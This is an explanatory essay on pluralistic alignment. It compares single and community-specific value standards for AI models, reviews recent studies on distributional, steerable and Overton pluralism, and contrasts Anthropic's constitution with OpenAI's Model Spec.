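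Caputo calls AI models "majoritarian machines" because the most common view in their training data determines how they treat a subject. This overstates the effect of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and so learns roughly how often each view appears. A view held by 40% of writers would still appear after that stage, but later training to earn high scores can reduce it to 2% of answers.

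Caputo's concern for minorities still applies after this correction, because public participation doesn't remove it. Caputo notes that when Anthropic drew up an experimental constitution with members of the public, it kept the principles that most participants supported and left out those that appealed only to a minority. Caputo would add higher principles for when a model should give the majority's view less weight, as Dworkin's judge does when basic rights are at stake.

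The analogy with judges works well for interpretation but much less well for authority. A judge in Guangzhou applies Guangzhou's theft thresholds and can ignore everyone else's, while a model has to serve many jurisdictions at once. Whether stealing 2,000 yuan is a crime depends on where the theft happened, so a model needs the location before it can answer from the local rule. Whether the threshold ought to be higher is a harder question, because no local rule answers it and people in the same city disagree.

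A defendant can also appeal, and the higher court's ruling guides judges in later cases. A user who gets a bad answer can ask again, but a better second answer doesn't help the next person. The user can also complain to the developer, but no independent body has to rule on the complaint. Caputo observes that legislatures can overturn courts' decisions by passing new laws, and wants the public to have a similar say over how models extend past cases to new ones.

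Judges get their authority from local law, but nobody in Jakarta or Munich appointed the company that trained an AI model used there. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a problem of delegation, like that between an employer and an employee. The developer, the user, the regulator and the people affected can all claim to be the one whose interests the AI should serve. A model could therefore openly do exactly what its developer wanted and still be badly aligned with the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that better engineering can't settle whose interests count, and that institutions must give affected communities a way to contest the choice.

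A model's lack of a mandate matters less when it only gives advice. Anyone can express an opinion about phone thieves without official authority, and the listener can ignore it, while a prisoner can't ignore a sentence. The objection applies fully when an agency lets a model decide who gets a benefit. Advice given to people in every country falls somewhere in between. Each person can reject it, but a slight lean in one direction could still move public opinion more than any single judge's rulings would.

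### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering AI models to reflect a range of human values instead of one averaged standard. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, uses the same three forms and explains what evidence each requires.

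Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as open to discussion. If a user asks whether a first-time phone thief should go to prison, an Overton-pluralist model gives the main defensible positions in one answer, which might include arguments for a short prison term, a community sentence and repaying the victim. Researchers test this by checking whether the answer covers the views that people hold, so a long list of invented positions would fail.

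A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. If it is told to put the victim's interests or rehabilitation first, it argues consistently from that priority. The steering succeeds only if people who hold the perspective would recognize it in the answer, since a model can change its answer a great deal and still produce a caricature.

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer about as often as people in some population do. If 60% of a country's people want a thief sent to prison, the model should recommend prison in about 60 of 100 separate conversations.

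These forms suit different tasks. A model that matches the distribution of people's opinions is useful to a researcher who wants to predict a survey, but it would make a terrible judge. If 60% of people favored prison for a theft, it would imprison about 60% of identical thieves, chosen at random. Frankel made much the same complaint about American sentencing. Such a model isn't much better as an adviser, because each user gets one answer with no sign that another user got the opposite. An Overton answer avoids this by giving all the defensible positions, but a court would still have to choose a sentence.

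Each form also needs a reference population, and the result can depend on which one the developer picks. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicted 20% for the first group and 80% for the second would match the overall figure of 50% but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

### What researchers have achieved so far

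In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tried to make a small Llama model match American public opinion, using responses to 1,506 multiple-choice questions from a national survey panel. One question asked about federal spending to help future generations; 54% of respondents called education a top priority, and 4% said the government should not increase spending on it. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions to reproduce the share of respondents who chose each answer, and held out 15% for the final test.

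The original model's average distance from the public's answers was 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match. Training reduced the distance to 0.13 on unseen questions, so a model can learn something general about how a population divides. But adjusting a single setting, which controls how spread out all the model's answers are, reduced the distance to 0.17. This achieved more than half of the improvement without teaching the model anything about particular topics. Similar training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* damaged the model's creative writing, and Jo considers such side effects unpredictable.

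Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested whether 17 models could adopt the preferences of particular groups. They collected posts and replies from 6,919 Reddit communities, gave each model a description of a community, and asked which of several replies (four on average) that community would like best. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, while guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Models did worse with smaller communities, which are the most likely to hold unusual norms. The newest models tested date from 2025, so later ones may well do better. Upvotes are also a rough guide to values, since people upvote jokes and early comments too.

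Models seem to reflect a person's values better when told what that person cares about than when told which groups the person belongs to. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, gave 959 Americans a questionnaire that measures how much they care about each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and kindness. The researchers chose 152 very different profiles and wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, they picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the person and instructed the model to reflect them. The answers matched people's values better than answers based on age, gender, ethnicity and politics. They were also a better match than answers based on all 19 values, probably because most of those values had nothing to do with the dilemma.

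Steering a model with a value profile can substantially improve its predictions of survey behavior. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 44.5% to 57.4% on the religion part of the test. The same study gives reason for caution about how researchers score values. When several models rated the same texts, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Asking models to rank texts against each other cut this to 29%, which is still high for such a basic question.

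There is much less evidence about Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 38 combinations of aim and population in the research, but only four concern Overton pluralism, and all four treat the population as a whole. In a small related test, Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well. Some gave the mainstream view when the people affected held several views. Bao and colleagues designed the prompts to be hard, so the result doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, but it does suggest that they often miss a disagreement unless someone points it out.

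### The case for one standard

One argument for a single standard is equality. If a woman asks what she can do about a husband who controls her money, a model that follows her community's norms might tell her to obey him. It would tell a woman elsewhere about bank accounts, lawyers and shelters, and the first woman needs that information at least as much. A single standard also protects people from governments that want models to give a local version of the truth.

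A single public standard is also easier to check. Researchers can test a model against it in many languages and report where the model fails. With thousands of local standards, a developer could explain almost any strange answer as respect for somebody's values.

Under a single standard, the developer would have to choose one of several reasonable answers to a question like the phone thief's, on behalf of people who never gave it that authority. The best reply in defense of a single standard is that models should be consistent in their approach instead of their outcomes. A model could always give accurate facts, present the main positions fairly and leave the choice to the user. On this view, Overton pluralism is itself a single standard.

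This reply works for most requests for advice, but it doesn't make the procedure neutral, because someone must still decide which positions are defensible enough to include. It also fails when the model has to act. A model that moderates a forum must remove a comment or leave it up, and one that screens benefit claims must approve a claim or not.

### The case for separate standards

Lin and Wei argue for aligning models with communities. They say a universal standard pushes minority norms aside, while a separate model for every person would cost too much and have too little data. A community's members share norms, and its combined behavior is less erratic than one person's. There is also a democratic argument. If a town may set its own rules about noise or alcohol, it seems odd for a foreign company to decide how the town's AI assistant talks about them.

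Suppose two towns of equal size disagree about whether phone thieves should go to prison. In the first, 90% of people think they should, and in the second, 30% do. A single model trained on both towns' views outputs yes, and 60% of people agree with it. If each town has its own model, the first outputs yes and the second outputs no, and 90% and 70% of residents agree with their town's model, or 80% overall.

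That is a clear gain, but not for the 30% of the second town who favored prison, who are 15% of all the people in the example. They used to get an answer they agreed with, and now they don't. Local standards help people who are a minority in the world but a majority at home, and can hurt people who are a majority in the world but a minority at home.

A group's dissenters may also be the people who most need protection from it. Lin and Wei described each community using its 50 most upvoted posts, which is a sensible way to find its dominant norms but not its dissenters. Dissenters in a religion or a country can't leave as easily as members of a subreddit can, so they have the greatest need for answers from outside the group.

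The groups are also hard to define. A Catholic nurse in Munich belongs to a city, a church, a profession and a generation, and these groups may disagree. Whoever assigns her to one of them has made a value judgment on her behalf. Using narrower groups doesn't solve this, because each group soon has too few respondents. A survey of 1,000 people, divided by two sexes, five age bands and five religions, leaves about 20 people per group. If 60% of a group that size favor something, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that group labels encourage stereotypes by treating members as alike.

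The researchers would instead steer the model to each person's own values, so that dissenters aren't held to their group's norms. But the model may then tell people what they want to hear. Suppose an ambitious man asks whether to accept a promotion that would take him far from his sick mother. The researchers instruct the model to emphasize the values he ranks highly and play down relevant ones he ranks low. If he cares less than most people about family duty, the advice may leave out the consideration he tends to neglect. Their measure of success wouldn't reveal this, because it rewards answers that reflect his priorities.

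A developer could limit the damage by letting a person's values affect what the model recommends but not which facts it presents. The model would tell the man that the promotion fits his ambitions and also that his mother's illness may leave him only a year with her, which is probably what a good friend would tell him too.

### Shared limits with variation inside them

Courts have long allowed local choice within common limits. European states may weigh morals differently under the same convention, and Chinese provinces choose theft thresholds within a national range. Bao and colleagues propose something similar for AI models. A model would first apply firm limits on matters such as safety, legality and privacy. If the request was unclear, it would then ask for more information or pass the case to a person. Where people still disagreed, it could present several positions, adapt to a legitimate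 local context or leave the matter to a process that includes the people affected.

A firm limit can rule out options that a heavy weight in a score would allow. Suppose one draft of a hospital memo scores 9 for usefulness and 1 for privacy because it names patients, while another scores 5 and 4. With equal weights, the first wins by 10 to 9. If the developer requires a privacy score of at least 3, the first draft is rejected, however useful it is. Doubling the weight on privacy would also make this draft lose, but whatever the weight, a memo that names patients could still win if it were useful enough.

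Some limits should clearly apply everywhere. If a model refused to help build a biological weapon in one country but agreed in another, the refusal would protect nobody, because the weapon and the instructions can both cross borders. Value pluralism doesn't justify an exception for any country, since no reasonable ranking of values permits mass murder.

Other safety rules can apply equally to everyone and still give different people different results. Bao and colleagues describe a security expert who asks for code to analyze a software weakness. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to the expert, but helping everyone who asks would assist criminals. The model could instead apply the same rule to everyone by asking whether the person has permission to test the system, so that the answer depends on a fact about the user. However, people can lie about their permission, and a model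 can't check a claim the way a court can.

The hard part is deciding what the limits should cover. Limits that cover only catastrophes won't help a woman whose community wants her to obey her husband, but limits that cover everything the developer considers unjust leave no room for local variation. Basic rights are a natural middle position, and most countries have at least signed treaties that list some. But Lithuania had signed the European Convention on Human Rights when it restricted a book of fairy tales. People who agree on a list of rights will still disagree about what it forbids, and an AI company has no court above it to settle these disagreements.

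### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Both companies use a version of shared limits with adjustable defaults. Anthropic's current constitution dates from 21 January 2026 and is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It is written mainly for Claude and relies heavily on explaining the reasons for Claude's intended values. It includes a few absolute prohibitions. On contested moral and political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, which usually means giving balanced information and not volunteering an opinion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) doesn't fully cover some models Anthropic built for specialized uses, so even Anthropic's models don't all follow one standard.

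OpenAI's document is closer to a legal hierarchy. *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and guidelines work as defaults. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, says that users and developers can change most of the document's rules within fixed boundaries, and that models should avoid steering users with an agenda.

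The two companies want much the same behavior on contested questions but differ more in method. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment about reasons, which should help in situations that no rule covers but makes the result harder to predict. OpenAI's ranking makes it clearer whose instruction takes priority, though it doesn't resolve what a vague instruction means. The contrast resembles the one between standards and rules in sentencing, and neither document is purely one or the other.

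OpenAI has also checked its standard, the Model Spec, against public opinion. It had a model rank possible answers according to the Spec and found that people agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and people disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average is therefore least informative on the subjects where people's values differ most. OpenAI changed some wording in response, so the public had some influence, but the company decided which changes to accept.

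Rules for teenagers show how one standard can allow for relevant differences. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle relationships with them. These principles depend on the user's age but apply to teenagers in any country.

Local norms are harder to accommodate. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behavior because of local laws, especially changes that could affect people's basic rights. The changes OpenAI lists for August 2026 don't concern this promise. Openness lets users and journalists object, but it doesn't establish which laws the company should follow. If a country required models to warn children away from stories about same-sex couples, OpenAI could comply, announce that it had done so and still keep its promise.

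Under both documents, customers control most of the permitted variation. A business building on Claude or ChatGPT's underlying models can change many defaults, and users can adjust them further. A town, a church or a profession cannot do this unless it becomes a customer. This arrangement suits a company that wants a chatbot to sound formal or discuss only its own products. But it is a weak basis for deciding how a model should treat a community's contested values, because the business that sets the defaults may have no more authority over that community than the developer does.
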